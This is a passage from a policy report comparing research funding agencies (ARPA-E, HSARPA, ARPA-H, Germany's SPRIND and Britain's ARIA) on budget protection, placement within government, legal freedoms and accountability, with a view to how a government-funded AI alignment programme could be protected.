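The National Academies' second evaluation, in August 2026, was more enthusiastic. Congress had allowed the committee to recommend closing ARPA-E, but the committee instead recommended reliable funding and an extra $80 million a year to help successful projects grow. By then the agency had put more than $4.2 billion into over 1,700 projects, and companies formed from those projects had raised $15.2 billion in private equity, according to *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026).

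The committee also found that ARPA-E has been hiring more program directors who are late in their careers or come from national laboratories, and fewer who have worked only in industry, which could make the agency more cautious (Lowry, 2026, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*).

None of this evidence proves that evaluations saved ARPA-E, since members of Congress may have supported it for other reasons, such as grants to universities and companies in their states. An alignment programme would also find it harder to produce such numbers, because its best results might not lead to new companies. Its managers would benefit from agreeing on other signs of progress before a government proposes to cut its funding.

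### Would this work in Britain?

ARPA-E survived because the people who wanted to close it did not control its money. ARIA mostly lacks this protection, because British ministers draw up the spending plans and a government with a Commons majority can almost always pass them. MPs may vote to reduce or reject a plan, but they cannot add money that ministers haven't asked for, and the Lords have very little power over spending.

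If a British government had wanted to do to ARIA what Trump tried to do to ARPA-E in 2017, it could have put less money for ARIA in its own plans without needing Parliament to agree to a cut. A sympathetic backbencher could have made speeches, asked questions and perhaps organised a rebellion, but she could not have written a larger sum into the budget, as Congress did for ARPA-E.

Britain also has no real equivalent of the Impoundment Control Act. When Parliament approves spending, it generally sets a limit and does not order ministers to spend the money. ARIA's underspend in 2025–26 was lawful. If a minister had caused the underspend by withholding part of the grant, an auditor could have criticised the decision, but Parliament's approval of the larger sum would not by itself have made the withholding illegal.

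A US president cannot repeal the law that created ARPA-E, and that limit does not expire. ARIA is protected from abolition for only ten years, after which a British government with a majority should usually be able to dissolve it.

One advantage of the British system is that the government uses spending reviews to plan budgets several years ahead. A supportive government can therefore give ARIA more predictable funding than Congress gives ARPA-E, but only while that government stays in office.

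This makes agreement between the parties more important in Britain than in the United States. ARPA-E could grow without the president's support because Congress had its own power to fund it. A British alignment programme that lost the governing party's support would have to wait until ministers changed their minds or voters elected a different government.

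## Does it matter where in government the agency sits?

Congress kept funding ARPA-E in 2017, but its parent, the Department of Energy, still held up its awards for months. A parent department can do more damage to an agency that is new and has few supporters. The Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA), which Congress created in 2002, never really developed into a copy of DARPA. Twenty years later, Congress created the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) and took more care to separate it from its parent organisation. The separation worked fairly well, except that the second Trump administration fired ARPA-H's director within a month of taking office.

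### How HSARPA got lost in its department

HSARPA began on generous terms. Congress passed the Homeland Security Act about a year after the attacks of September 2001, and authorised $500 million for an Acceleration Fund in the agency's first year. The US Code's *Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2017) says the fund is for research on threats to homeland security, "particularly acts of terrorism". HSARPA's director could use it to pay companies, universities and research centres for anything from basic research to the quick deployment of new equipment. The director could also hire people under special rules, for up to five years before any extension, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security*, a summary of the current law.

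The same law had two weaknesses. It only authorised the $500 million, and HSARPA had to wait for the 2004 budget to start funding outside research, according to AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association. HSARPA's director also reported to the under secretary who ran the department's whole science and technology directorate, not to the Homeland Security Secretary.

That directorate did not let HSARPA operate as a separate unit. Bonvillian explains in *IARPA*, a chapter on the intelligence agencies' version of DARPA, that HSARPA ended up inside a more traditional budget and policy office. Unlike DARPA's managers, HSARPA's presumably had to convince officials outside the agency who had other priorities. Much of HSARPA's early team, which included many people from DARPA, left in frustration.

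HSARPA's work was also different from the start. In January 2004 its director, David Bolka, said that only about 10% of it was comparable to DARPA's, and called HSARPA "a little bit of an unfortunate title" (Government Executive, *Homeland Security research agency has lofty vision*, 2004). AFCEA lists the agency's planned subjects as detecting biological and chemical agents, deterring nuclear and explosive attacks, and information security. The likely reason for the difference is that the department was less than a year old and had airports, ports and borders to protect, and a department with such immediate duties will usually prefer technology it can use within a year to ideas that might take fifteen years to work.

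HSARPA's later status depended on who ran the directorate. SourceWatch's *Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency*, a wiki and so a weak source, describes it as one of the directorate's three portfolios, with "Innovation" added to its name. The under secretary who served from 2009 to 2013 tried to re-establish HSARPA, but the first Trump administration moved away from it again. Bonvillian's account is only a few sentences long, and people who had enjoyed DARPA's freedom were perhaps the most likely to find an ordinary department frustrating. But he thought HSARPA's operating problems were serious enough to leave it out of his comparison of DARPA's imitators.

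The government stopped HSARPA from working like DARPA without abolishing it. HSARPA still exists in law, with a director, a fund and special hiring rules. A government could do the same to an alignment agency, and the change would not show in the statute.

### Should ARPA-H go inside the NIH?

In 2021 the Biden administration asked Congress for $6.5 billion to set up ARPA-H inside the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest American funder of medical research. Congress provided $1 billion in March 2022. By then, politicians and researchers were arguing about whether ARPA-H belonged in the NIH.

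The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* (2023) sets out the arguments for and against placing ARPA-H within the NIH. The administration argued that ARPA-H's goals fell within the NIH's mission, and that putting them together would help scientists collaborate and prevent two agencies from paying for the same work. Opponents considered the NIH conventional and averse to risk, and feared that its leaders and habits would carry over to the new agency. The NIH awards most of its money through peer review, which ARPA-H was supposed to avoid.

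Witnesses at a House hearing that February said ARPA-H had to be independent to avoid being slowed by bureaucracy, according to *Witnesses argue for ARPA-H as independent agency, but duplication a nagging concern* (McCarty, 2022). Several members of Congress raised the more basic objection that ARPA-H would duplicate existing research wherever in government it was placed.

Congress at first let the health secretary, Xavier Becerra, decide where to put ARPA-H. He had 30 days, and supporters of making it a separate agency lobbied hard, according to The Scientist's *ARPA-H to Be Within NIH but Independently Managed by HHS*. On 30 March he put it in the NIH but had its director report to him.

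The next day he defended the plan to a House committee. Members of both parties worried that the president's next budget gave the NIH very little extra money but ARPA-H a large increase, according to AAMC's *HHS Secretary Outlines ARPA-H Plan, Other Budget Priorities at House Hearing*. This is a good reason not to let an established funder control a new one's budget. With that control, the head of the NIH would have to choose between funding ARPA-H and funding institutes that thousands of scientists already depend on.

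In mid-March, two weeks before Becerra's decision, a Senate committee approved a bill to put ARPA-H in the NIH. But the bill required the agency's headquarters to be away from both Washington and the NIH campus, and barred it from hiring anyone who had worked at the NIH in the previous three years. In June the House instead passed a bill to make ARPA-H a separate agency within the health department.

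The final law, in December 2022, was closer to the Senate's version and kept Becerra's reporting line. It gave ARPA-H a much stronger position than HSARPA had:

| | HSARPA | ARPA-H |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Science directorate of the homeland security department | NIH, within the health department |
| Who picks the director | Homeland Security Secretary | President, for a four-year term |
| Who the director reports to | An under secretary | Health Secretary |
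| Money | An Acceleration Fund, with the agency inside a budget and policy office | Its own account under the Secretary's office |
| Staff | Special hiring rules | Special hiring rules, and normally nobody who has recently worked at the NIH |

ARPA-H must have offices in at least three parts of the country, none of them on the NIH campus, though it may have one in the Washington area. It does not need the NIH's peer reviewers to approve its projects. The Secretary can choose to exempt it from other NIH policies.

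As a further protection, other federal agencies can't require ARPA-H's director to submit her testimony to Congress for approval beforehand, as long as she makes clear that the views are her own. If the NIH or the department were giving ARPA-H too little money or too few staff, she could tell Congress, which sets its budget.

The compromise also had practical advantages. Renee Wegrzyn, the first director, said the NIH handled computing and security checks, which let her team concentrate on hiring programme managers and starting programmes. HSARPA's parent department was new and probably had less help to give.

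But ARPA-H's separation from the NIH was in some ways weaker in practice. The law requires ARPA-H's budget request to be separate from those for the NIH's other accounts, yet the agency's first request went to Congress as part of the NIH's overall request. The Congressional Research Service asked whether Congress had intended this, and how much control the NIH's director would have over ARPA-H's operations.

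### A new president and a new director

On 14 February 2025, the Trump administration fired Wegrzyn with more than a year of her term left. The health department did not criticise her work. Its spokesman said agencies' leadership often changes "to align with the incoming president's priorities" (McKenzie, 2025, *ARPA-H Director Fired by Trump Administration*). Under American law, a fixed term normally limits how long an official can serve but does not stop the president from removing her sooner.

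Jason Roos ran the agency as acting director for eight months. Alicia Jackson took over on 20 October and reports directly to the Health Secretary, according to ARPA-H's *Alicia Jackson*. Jackson founded a women's health company and had been deputy director of DARPA's biology office, where Wegrzyn had also worked. So the administration replaced one expert with another. However, it chose a former adviser at the Department of Government Efficiency to lead the Office of Naval Research, according to FABBS's *New Leadership of ARPA-H and ONR* (2025).

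ARPA-H's agenda has also changed. The agency first emphasised work on cancer and on health problems that companies had little reason to tackle. Under Trump and his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., it has turned towards chronic disease and using AI to speed up treatments, as Chun (2026) reports in *ARPA-H Emerges As Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding And Staffing Fluctuations*. In 2025 it ended three programmes, on hospital cybersecurity, AI for medical imaging and preventive care. It laid off at least 15 people early in 2026.

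It's hard to tell how much of this is political. ARPA-style agencies are supposed to end programmes, and one of the three was about AI, which the new leadership favours. Other research continued, including a programme on healthy ageing that ARPA-H started in the last weeks of the Biden administration.

The health department cancelled $500 million of research on mRNA vaccines. The money came from a different part of the department than ARPA-H, but ARPA-H's chief data officer resigned over the decision, calling it "the single most stupid thing they could be doing", according to Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H data chief departs over disagreement with mRNA vaccine rollback*. So an agency can lose good people over what its parent department does elsewhere, even if its own research is untouched. An alignment agency might lose staff for the same reason if its ministry also bought AI weapons.

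Jackson, by contrast, told Fierce Biotech in *ARPA-H director eyes future beyond vaccines, 'winning the biotech race' against China* that new technologies could make vaccines obsolete. She is keen on antibodies that protect people directly. Anna Durbin, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, objects that antibodies cost much more than vaccines and require repeated doses because they don't train the immune system.

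ARPA-H's director reports to Kennedy, which gives her an obvious reason to look for alternatives to vaccines. But she may just think antibodies are promising, and the administration has also questioned the safety of two antibody products for infants. When asked about the cancelled mRNA research, she said that ARPA-H develops technology and that Congress, the public and regulators decide how to use it.

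### Who protected ARPA-H's money?

Access to the Health Secretary has not protected ARPA-H from proposed cuts. For the 2027 fiscal year, Trump asked Congress to cut its budget by 37%, from $1.5 billion to $945 million (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*). The proposed cut for the NIH was about 11%.

Congress has been more generous. In 2025 a Senate committee rejected the administration's proposal and approved $1.5 billion, according to FABBS's *Senate Advances Budgets for Health and Education Agencies* (2025). SfN's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports that Congress then approved the same amount for 2026. In June 2026 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee again proposed $1.5 billion, according to AAMC's *House Subcommittee Advances FY 2027 HHS Spending Bill*. ARPA-H received the same amount in 2023, so inflation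 has reduced what its budget can buy.

Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law funded military construction at roughly the previous year's level until 11 December, and presumably did the same for ARPA-H.

Congress has also refused to let the administration reorganise the health department. Trump and Kennedy proposed a large new agency that would have put about $20 billion of programmes under Kennedy's control. Congress rejected the plan in 2025, and Faust (2026) thought it was about to do so again (*The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*).

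### How a parent absorbs a small agency

Suppose an alignment agency with 30 staff sits inside a government science directorate. A programme manager wants £20 million for five years of theoretical work. The agency's director agrees, but the directorate's finance office sets the agency's budget each year and asks how the work serves current priorities. The programme manager settles for two years of funding, and some of the researchers she hoped to fund take longer contracts elsewhere. She also wants to recruit someone from an AI company, but the personnel office can offer only a civil-service salary, and hiring takes six months.

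If criminals use AI agents to attack a hospital, the minister may want advice within days, and the agency's staff may be the only people in the department who can give it. Once they have helped, he is likely to ask them again. Each request is reasonable, but after a few years most of the staff could be testing products and writing briefings, even though nobody told them to stop their research.

HSARPA had the budget problem and probably the urgent requests too. ARPA-H has some protection from both, because it has its own budget account and its director can bypass the NIH. But answering to a cabinet secretary also makes a director more visible. A new president could change ARPA-H quickly by firing its director, Wegrzyn, whereas HSARPA's director ranked so low in the department that removing him would hardly have mattered.

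Comparing the two agencies can't prove that the reporting line made the difference, because they also differ in many other ways. ARPA-H had a president who championed it and $2.5 billion in its first two budgets, and Congress could learn from twenty years of other people's mistakes. IARPA, which serves the intelligence agencies, also did well inside a large bureaucracy. Its first director came from DARPA and copied its methods, and its managers have broad freedom within their budgets. DARPA itself is part of the Pentagon. An agency can succeed inside a department if its leaders can decide what to fund and whom to hire.

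### Which ministry for an alignment agency?

A science ministry would probably have the fewest emergencies, and its officials would be used to research that takes decades. But older research funders there would compete with the agency for money and might want it to adopt their rules on peer review.

A business ministry would understand AI companies better, but its minister would also be responsible for helping them grow. If the agency found that a profitable kind of AI system was unsafe, its own minister might be the most unhappy with the finding. Britain now has a single department for business and science, so an alignment programme at ARIA probably faces the pressures of both kinds of ministry.

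A defence ministry would have more money and a strong interest in AI systems that follow orders. An agency housed there would have to keep showing that its work was useful to the armed forces, as DARPA's AI researchers had to in the 1970s.

A security ministry would take dangerous AI seriously, but it would also have the most urgent questions for the agency to answer, as the homeland security department did in 2003. Recruitment could be slow too. New programme managers at IARPA can't start until they have a high-level security clearance, which takes months and sometimes more than a year. Most of IARPA's research is unclassified, though, and foreign researchers can take part and publish their results, so secrecy is less of a problem than one might expect.

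I would be inclined to choose the science ministry, provided that the agency had its own budget line and could hire for itself.

In Britain, however, that choice might not last. A prime minister can reorganise departments without Parliament first passing a new Act, as Andy Burnham did in July 2026, so an agency that began under a science minister could end up under someone with quite different priorities.

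## What did Germany change when it freed SPRIND from budget and procurement rules?

Around the start of 2024, the SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz (SPRIND Freedom Act) gave SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, more control over its awards, money, pay and investments. The law didn't exempt SPRIND from procurement rules, and the federal government is still the agency's only owner. SPRIND kept funding new projects after Germany reorganised its ministries in May 2025. It is therefore a good test of whether administrative freedom protects an agency's agenda or only makes the agency faster.

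### A state investor that couldn't buy shares

The German government founded SPRIND, a limited company (GmbH), in Leipzig in December 2019. SPRIND looks for "Sprunginnovationen" (leap innovations), which could transform a market or solve a major technological, social or environmental problem. It had about 80 staff in March 2024, according to *Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the federal government's answer to questions from MPs. With its answer, the government published a December 2024 evaluation of SPRIND by the research institute Fraunhofer ISI, the consultancy Technopolis and a law firm.

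Anyone can send SPRIND an idea at any time. If its staff see enough potential, SPRIND pays the inventor to test it, usually for six to nine months, under what it calls a validation contract. By autumn 2024 it had received about 2,100 ideas and funded 90 of these tests. It also runs competitions, called Challenges, in which it sets a problem and drops some teams after each stage.

SPRIND's main difficulty used to come after a successful test. It couldn't buy shares in the inventor's company, so it could provide large, long-term funding only by setting up a wholly owned subsidiary. The federal government financed each subsidiary with a loan for up to five years. EU state aid rules barred the subsidiary from trading, so it couldn't even sell a test product. An inventor who later wanted to take the technology to market had to buy back the intellectual property for several times the loan's value.

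Negotiating these arrangements typically took six to nine months. SPRIND then needed a decision from its supervisory board and a loan application. The subsidiaries budgeted one year at a time and had to justify paying anyone more than the public-sector scale. SPRIND also had to clear a great deal with its owner, the government. Some inventors gave up and looked for money elsewhere.

The coalition that took office in 2021 promised to improve SPRIND's legal and financial position quickly, as quoted by the chemical industry association VCI (2023). Rafael Laguna de la Vera, SPRIND's founding director, supported the bill that followed. In written evidence to the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, SPRIND welcomed the power to invest in companies and said it urgently needed the freedom to use some money beyond the budget year. The Bundestag passed the bill on 17 November 2023, and the upper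 house approved it four weeks later (Bundesrat, 2023).

### What the Act allows

The Act takes up only three pages in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz* (2023), the justice ministry's published text. Much of it depends on a few terms from German administrative law:

| Term | Meaning | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Beleihung | The state gives public powers to a private-law body | Lets SPRIND award public money in its own name |
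| Selbstbewirtschaftung | Money counts as spent once the state allocates it, and stays available in later years | Allows this for up to 30% of SPRIND's innovation funding |
| Beteiligung | A stake in a company | Lets SPRIND buy up to 25% without the government's consent |
| Besserstellungsverbot | A ban on publicly funded bodies paying more than the federal government does | Lets SPRIND make exceptions for compelling reasons |
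| Rechtsaufsicht | Supervision of whether a body obeys the law | Gives this to the research ministry |
| Fachaufsicht | Supervision of how a body does its job | Gives the research ministry a limited form of this |

The Beleihung matters most for SPRIND's independence. A contract between SPRIND and the research and economics ministries sets out the details. Under it, the research ministry does not check individual funding decisions in advance, but it can demand a report on any of them at any time. Under the Act, the ministry is to focus on whether SPRIND has suitable procedures and uses money economically. SPRIND must promptly tell the ministry about legal breaches, doubtful questions and difficulties.

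The 30% in the budget provision is a ceiling, and the annual budget determines how much SPRIND gets on these terms. Under the Act, half of any proceeds from selling shares or exploiting intellectual property should also go back into innovation funding. That provision has had little effect so far. SPRIND's only outside income up to June 2026 was about €250,000 from a competition run by the University of Chicago.

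If SPRIND wants more than 25% of a company, the finance ministry has four weeks to object, and silence counts as consent. If the ministry objects, it must decide within three months of receiving the full application, or SPRIND may go ahead. As of June 2026, SPRIND had never needed to request this consent.

SPRIND has more freedom over pay than ARIA, whose exemption from the Treasury's limits covers only 24 posts and expires in 2032. SPRIND decides for itself when it has a compelling reason to pay more, and the Act sets no maximum number of posts and no end date. SPRIND can also allow higher pay at its subsidiaries and at companies in which it has a stake. This freedom would be very useful to an alignment agency competing with AI companies for staff.

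The Act does not exempt SPRIND from procurement law. A validation contract is legally a purchase of services, and EU law requires a Europe-wide tender above a threshold, which was €221,000 in 2024. SPRIND keeps these contracts below the threshold because, in a tender, another company could win the contract to test the inventor's own idea. A German law could not have removed the EU threshold, but the Act makes it less of a problem by letting SPRIND follow a successful test with a grant, a loan or an investment.

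### What the critics wanted

Germany didn't make two changes that several experts wanted when they gave evidence on the bill. They thought the research ministry didn't need to supervise how SPRIND did its job. SPRIND already had a supervisory board with members from the ministries. The experts also wanted the finance ministry to settle disputed investments in four weeks instead of three months, as an earlier law allows for some research institutes.

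The organisations that run grant programmes for ministries argued that the government shouldn't free SPRIND alone, because the same rules held back the whole innovation system (Netzwerk der Projektträger, *Administrative Fesseln der Innovationsförderung abstreifen*, 2023). They stood to benefit from a wider reform, but they had a point, since most German researchers will never receive money from SPRIND. The Act covers only SPRIND and, on a few points, the companies it supports.

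Other critics wanted tighter control. In a submission listed in the Bundestag's lobby register, one interest group asked for regular checks on how SPRIND spent its "immense" budget and for more openness about its decisions. The Act gives federal auditors access to SPRIND and required two evaluations, but it doesn't oblige SPRIND to publish its reasons for choosing projects.

### Did SPRIND get faster?

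SPRIND can probably invest in companies faster than before, though the evidence is limited. Within about nine months of the Act, it had bought one stake and made one convertible loan, which it can later exchange for shares. SPRIND's accounts show €5 million in company stakes and €12.5 million in convertible loans at the end of 2024, up from nothing a year earlier. By the end of 2025, the figures were €13 million and €20.2 million, according to the German government. The evaluators found that several inventors who had turned down a subsidiary were very interested in the new kinds of funding.

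They reported that SPRIND had also become much quicker at assessing ideas, but they were comparing 2022–23 with 2020–21, both before the Act. Despite its new legal freedom, SPRIND has since had too few people to keep up with demand. It received 686 ideas in 2025, up from 447 the year before, and the share of planned assessments it completed fell from 78% to 64%. In the first quarter of 2026, it had signed contracts for only 44% of the projects selected for funding, against a target of 80%.

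The results are also hard to judge. By April 2026, SPRIND had supported 314 projects and decided that 172 of them would not achieve the breakthrough it hoped for, which is a healthy sign in an ARPA-style agency. In a December 2025 survey, 81 teams reported revenue, and the total reported across all projects was about €71 million for the year. Teams also said they had raised about €2.80 of private money for every euro of public money. But only 162 of the 235 teams replied, and nobody knows how much they would have raised without SPRIND.

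The 2024 evaluation was favourable overall, apart from its criticism of the subsidiaries. It wasn't wholly independent, because the research ministry paid for it and Fraunhofer ISI was also working with SPRIND on a programme about intellectual property.

### A new government and one fewer ministry

SPRIND's budget was growing quickly before the Act. The research and economics ministries together gave it €41 million in 2020, €169 million in 2023 and €217 million in 2024. The increase therefore can't be credited to the Act, although it did give SPRIND more ways to use the money.

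On 6 May 2025, Friedrich Merz's new coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats moved the economics ministry's responsibilities for SPRIND to the research ministry, according to the federal auditors' report on the research budget (Bundesrechnungshof, *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 30*, 2025). This should simplify SPRIND's work, since it has fewer officials to consult, but it may also make the agency more dependent on one minister.

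The change of government was a fairly easy test for SPRIND, as it was for ARIA in 2024. The parties in the new government had agreed to create SPRIND in 2018, and one of them, the Social Democrats, had also belonged to the government that passed the Act. A government led by the far-right AfD might treat SPRIND quite differently. AfD members put the 2026 questions to the government, asking whether some of SPRIND's projects were "ideologically driven" and how the government or parliament could reclaim, cut or reassign money already promised to SPRIND.

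The German government replied that it could use ordinary budget and contract law, its place on the supervisory board and, in particular, its position as sole owner. A hostile government would therefore already have the powers it needed.

The freedom to carry money over has given SPRIND some financial protection. The draft budget for 2026 required the research ministry to save €431 million during the year. The Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office, noted that the research and finance ministries had so far not cut the money that research institutions manage themselves, so the savings fell mainly on other programmes. Ministers could change this practice. SPRIND's reserve of self-managed money had grown by 11.6% by the end of 2024, and the Bundesrechnungshof advised the ministry to monitor it critically. As at ARPA-E, a large reserve could become a target for cuts.

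The government has not yet loosened the Act further. According to the AfD's questions, an evaluation in November 2025 concluded that the research ministry's supervision could be dispensed with because it added no recognisable benefit. Asked whether it would act on this, the government said only that the ministry and SPRIND were writing a paper on the principles of their cooperation.

### Faster, but not much harder to redirect

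The Act protects individual projects. Before it, the government itself lent the money for each subsidiary, so officials who disliked a project could have left its application unprocessed. SPRIND can now make the award itself. The government says that SPRIND and its supervisory board should judge a project's potential, and the ministry sets no performance targets for SPRIND. As of June 2026, the government had never used its power as owner to overrule the board.

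SPRIND's wider agenda is less secure. The research, economics and finance ministries each have a seat on the board of at most ten members, and two more seats should go to members of parliament. SPRIND's managers discuss their choice of subjects with the board and the ministries. The evaluators pointed out that some board members also represent the owner, which could limit SPRIND's independence. Their interviewees called this an abstract problem that had never caused a conflict, but that may only mean that SPRIND and the ministries have agreed so far.

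SPRIND's criteria for selecting projects are in an annex to its contract with the ministries, not in the Act. They include disruptive potential, economic effects, social implications and the quality of the team. The ministries could presumably renegotiate them with SPRIND, which the government owns, without a Bundestag vote. ARIA's framework document has a similar weakness.

Ministers can also influence SPRIND by giving it extra work. The Act lets it work as a contractor for the federal government, and one such project, on digital education, took up twelve posts. Most of the economics ministry's money for SPRIND in 2024 went to a fund for open-source software. The evaluators warned that politicians would bring SPRIND their own projects, and that a new government might have new priorities. They thought SPRIND should refuse work that another organisation could do.

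For alignment research, the Act's purpose may matter more than any of these powers. SPRIND must aim to create new economic value, especially in Germany and Europe, through innovative products, processes or services. ARIA's Act doesn't require its programmes to aim at economic growth.

An alignment project could still qualify as a leap innovation, because the definition includes solving an important technological problem. A start-up that sold tools for monitoring AI agents would suit SPRIND well, and could benefit from its new power to invest. A group of theorists with no product could apply for a grant, but would have to explain how their work might eventually lead to one.

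## Does ARIA's independence leave it too little accountable?

ARIA accounts for its money much as other British public bodies do, but it rarely has to explain its research choices to anyone outside government. Critics want an agency that spends so much public money to be more open. Supporters worry that more scrutiny would make its staff slower and more cautious. If ARIA gradually cut back an alignment programme, whether outsiders noticed would depend largely on its disclosure rules.

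### What ARIA has to disclose

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to request information held by the public bodies it lists. Ministers left ARIA off the list, according to Democracy for Sale, an investigative newsletter.

ARIA is also exempt from the ordinary procurement rules, which require public bodies to advertise large contracts and let suppliers compete for them. A new Procurement Act has replaced the regulations that applied in 2022, but ETC Group (2026), an environmental campaign group, still listed this exemption among its complaints in *ARIA: The UK's Dubious 'Deeptech' Agency*.

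Other duties do bind ARIA, as the House of Lords Library's 2021 briefing on the bill and later government statements show:

| Rule | Does it bind ARIA? | What outsiders can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of Information Act | No | Nothing directly, though they can ask universities and departments that work with ARIA |
| Procurement rules | No | Nothing, though ARIA publishes some of its plans voluntarily |
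| Environmental Information Regulations | Yes | What ARIA holds on matters likely to affect the environment, with exceptions |
| National Audit Office audit | Yes, every year | Whether the accounts are accurate and the spending was lawful |
| Annual report to Parliament | Yes | ARIA's own account of its programmes, and its finances |
| Parliamentary Ombudsman | Yes | Whether ARIA treated someone badly, if that person complains through an MP |
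| Public Records Act | Yes | What is in the files ARIA preserves, usually after about 20 years |

ARIA publishes more than the law requires. Every three months it lists its contracts and grants worth over £25,000 and the purchases it expects to make (ARIA, 2026). Readers can see who received money, but not why ARIA chose them or what objections its staff raised. If ARIA closed an alignment project in 2028 for a bad reason, its records of the decision might not become public until 2048.

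### A request about climate research

In August 2024 Democracy for Sale tested the environmental rules by asking ARIA who had won money from Scoping Our Planet, a programme to improve climate measurements, and what research they had promised to deliver. ARIA answered that this was not environmental information. It repeated this after an internal review, although by then it was willing to name the winners.

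The newsletter complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces both sets of rules. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) confirms that the environmental regulations apply to ARIA, which ARIA had not disputed. The Commissioner told ARIA that the information was environmental, and ARIA then released most of it. He also found that ARIA broke the law by missing the 20-working-day deadline.

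ARIA won part of the case, although Democracy for Sale called the outcome a victory. The Commissioner let ARIA withhold technical details of two projects, at the University of St Andrews and Cranfield University, because competitors could have used them. ARIA disclosed the planned results of the other nine projects in full. An information law can evidently open an agency's spending to scrutiny without exposing every unfinished idea.

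The environmental regulations would be of little use to someone worried about alignment. They might cover a question about how much electricity ARIA's AI hardware lab uses, but almost certainly not one about why ARIA had moved money from safety to hardware.

### Would requests overwhelm a small agency?

In 2021, ministers defended ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law mainly by arguing that requests would burden its small staff, though DARPA received only 47 requests in a year, about one a week. Chi Onwurah warned the Commons that the exemptions would give the government a "side-door to sleaze in science", according to Hansard. MPs rejected her party's amendment to remove both exemptions.

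Amanda Solloway, a business minister, had a better argument on procurement. She said that commissioning research was fundamentally different from ordinary buying, and that DARPA also worked outside the US government's standard contracting rules. But DARPA still answers freedom of information requests, so her comparison supports only ARIA's exemption from procurement rules.

The news site openDemocracy then used freedom of information law to request the papers behind the business department's decision to exempt ARIA from that law. The department tried to withhold them, but in 2022 the Information Commissioner ruled that it could not, as 5 Essex Chambers' *Looking Behind the Curtain* (2022) reports. In openDemocracy's *Revealed*, experts said the papers confirmed "how weak the government's case is".

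In July 2025 Patrick Vallance, then science minister, told the Lords that ARIA had spent 300 hours in a few months on requests for environmental information alone (Hansard, 2025). That is about eight weeks of full-time work for one person, which is an inconvenient but manageable burden for an agency of ARIA's size. ARIA also seems to have received few requests. A reply it sent that November is numbered 17 (ARIA, 2025), so if ARIA numbers them in order, it had received fewer than 20 in total.

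A wider right to information would bring more requests, perhaps far more than DARPA gets. One peer suggested that someone could use AI to generate 100,000 questions in half an hour. The Freedom of Information Act already offers some protection, since it lets public bodies refuse vexatious requests. A body like ARIA could also refuse a request if finding the information would take more than about 18 hours.

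Vallance was not persuaded by the comparison with DARPA, which he said was a much larger organisation. Labour has kept the exemption, although ministers could add ARIA to the list by order, without a new Act.

### £52 million for American firms

In 2026 Democracy for Sale and the Guardian investigated where ARIA's money goes. Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, found that £52 million of the £400 million ARIA had allocated in two years went to twelve American recipients. Nine were based in the United States, and three had American headquarters but had set up British companies very shortly before their awards. The six largest awards that the article describes account for about £43 million:

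| Recipient | Award | Purpose | Connection with Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar VC | £10.9m | Fellowships for AI researchers | Set up a UK subsidiary the day before |
| Rain Neuromorphics | Almost £9m | Energy-efficient AI | None given; it may no longer be trading |
| Fifty Years | £7m | Training scientists to start companies | Says it now has a team of 12 in Britain |
| Normal Computing | £6m | AI | Set up a UK company three weeks before; says it has spent 150% of the award in Britain |
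| A "venture cafe" company | £5.4m | Networking events for investors and entrepreneurs | Set up a UK company the same day |
| Motif Neurotech | £5m | A wearable device to measure and alter brain states | Says over half the money pays for work by a British start-up |

ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to "UK-based teams". It said that when it funds organisations abroad, it aims to bring scientific skills to Britain, and its contracts include protections meant to ensure that Britain benefits. Kanishka Narayan, then a technology minister, gave MPs the same figure in June (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He added that the conditions can require a recipient to set up in Britain or do some of the work there.

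These figures are compatible. The journalists' £52 million is 13% of the money they examined, and 14.6% of ARIA's 2025–26 awards by value went abroad, according to its annual report. The two sides also classify recipients differently, so ARIA can count an American-owned company with engineers in London as a UK-based team while a journalist counts it as a US firm.

ARIA's reply addresses where recipients spend the grant better than it addresses who profits later. By default, ARIA takes no shares or intellectual property from the companies it funds. Amin and Wichers understand that it charges a royalty on inventions commercialised outside Britain, but they could not establish how this works. Because ARIA is exempt from freedom of information law, it does not have to release the contracts on request.

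However, the journalists found the recipients in records that ARIA itself publishes. This counts in ARIA's favour, because a truly secretive agency would have been much harder to investigate.

Onwurah told them that the ARIA Act "requires the organisation to benefit the UK", but the Act only requires ARIA to consider the desirability of doing so. Paul Drayson, a former science minister, raised a similar complaint at a Lords hearing on 8 September 2026. He asked why most of ARIA's "activation partners", the organisations that help turn its research into companies, were American. He feared that they would become "acquisition partners" and take the best of ARIA's inventions abroad, according to Times Higher Education.

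Kathleen Fisher answered that the partners must set up in Britain and invest all of ARIA's money there. She also said it matters more that a young company "doesn't die" than where its investors live. But she accepted another criticism, that ARIA's funding is too concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and London.

ETC Group goes further, claiming that ARIA exists partly to align the British economy with American capitalism. Much of its evidence is the careers and friendships of ARIA's founders and advisers, which can show that they admire Silicon Valley but not that they chose grants to please it. The group also strongly opposes research on cooling the climate, so it had reasons to dislike ARIA regardless of the agency's disclosure rules.

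This kind of scrutiny could harm an alignment programme even when the critics have a fair point. If a team in California proves that a method for controlling AI agents is safe, Britain can use the result, whereas a new chip design is worth much more to its owner than to anyone else. An agency that had to show a national return on each grant would therefore find hardware easier to defend than alignment theory.

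### The chair's new job

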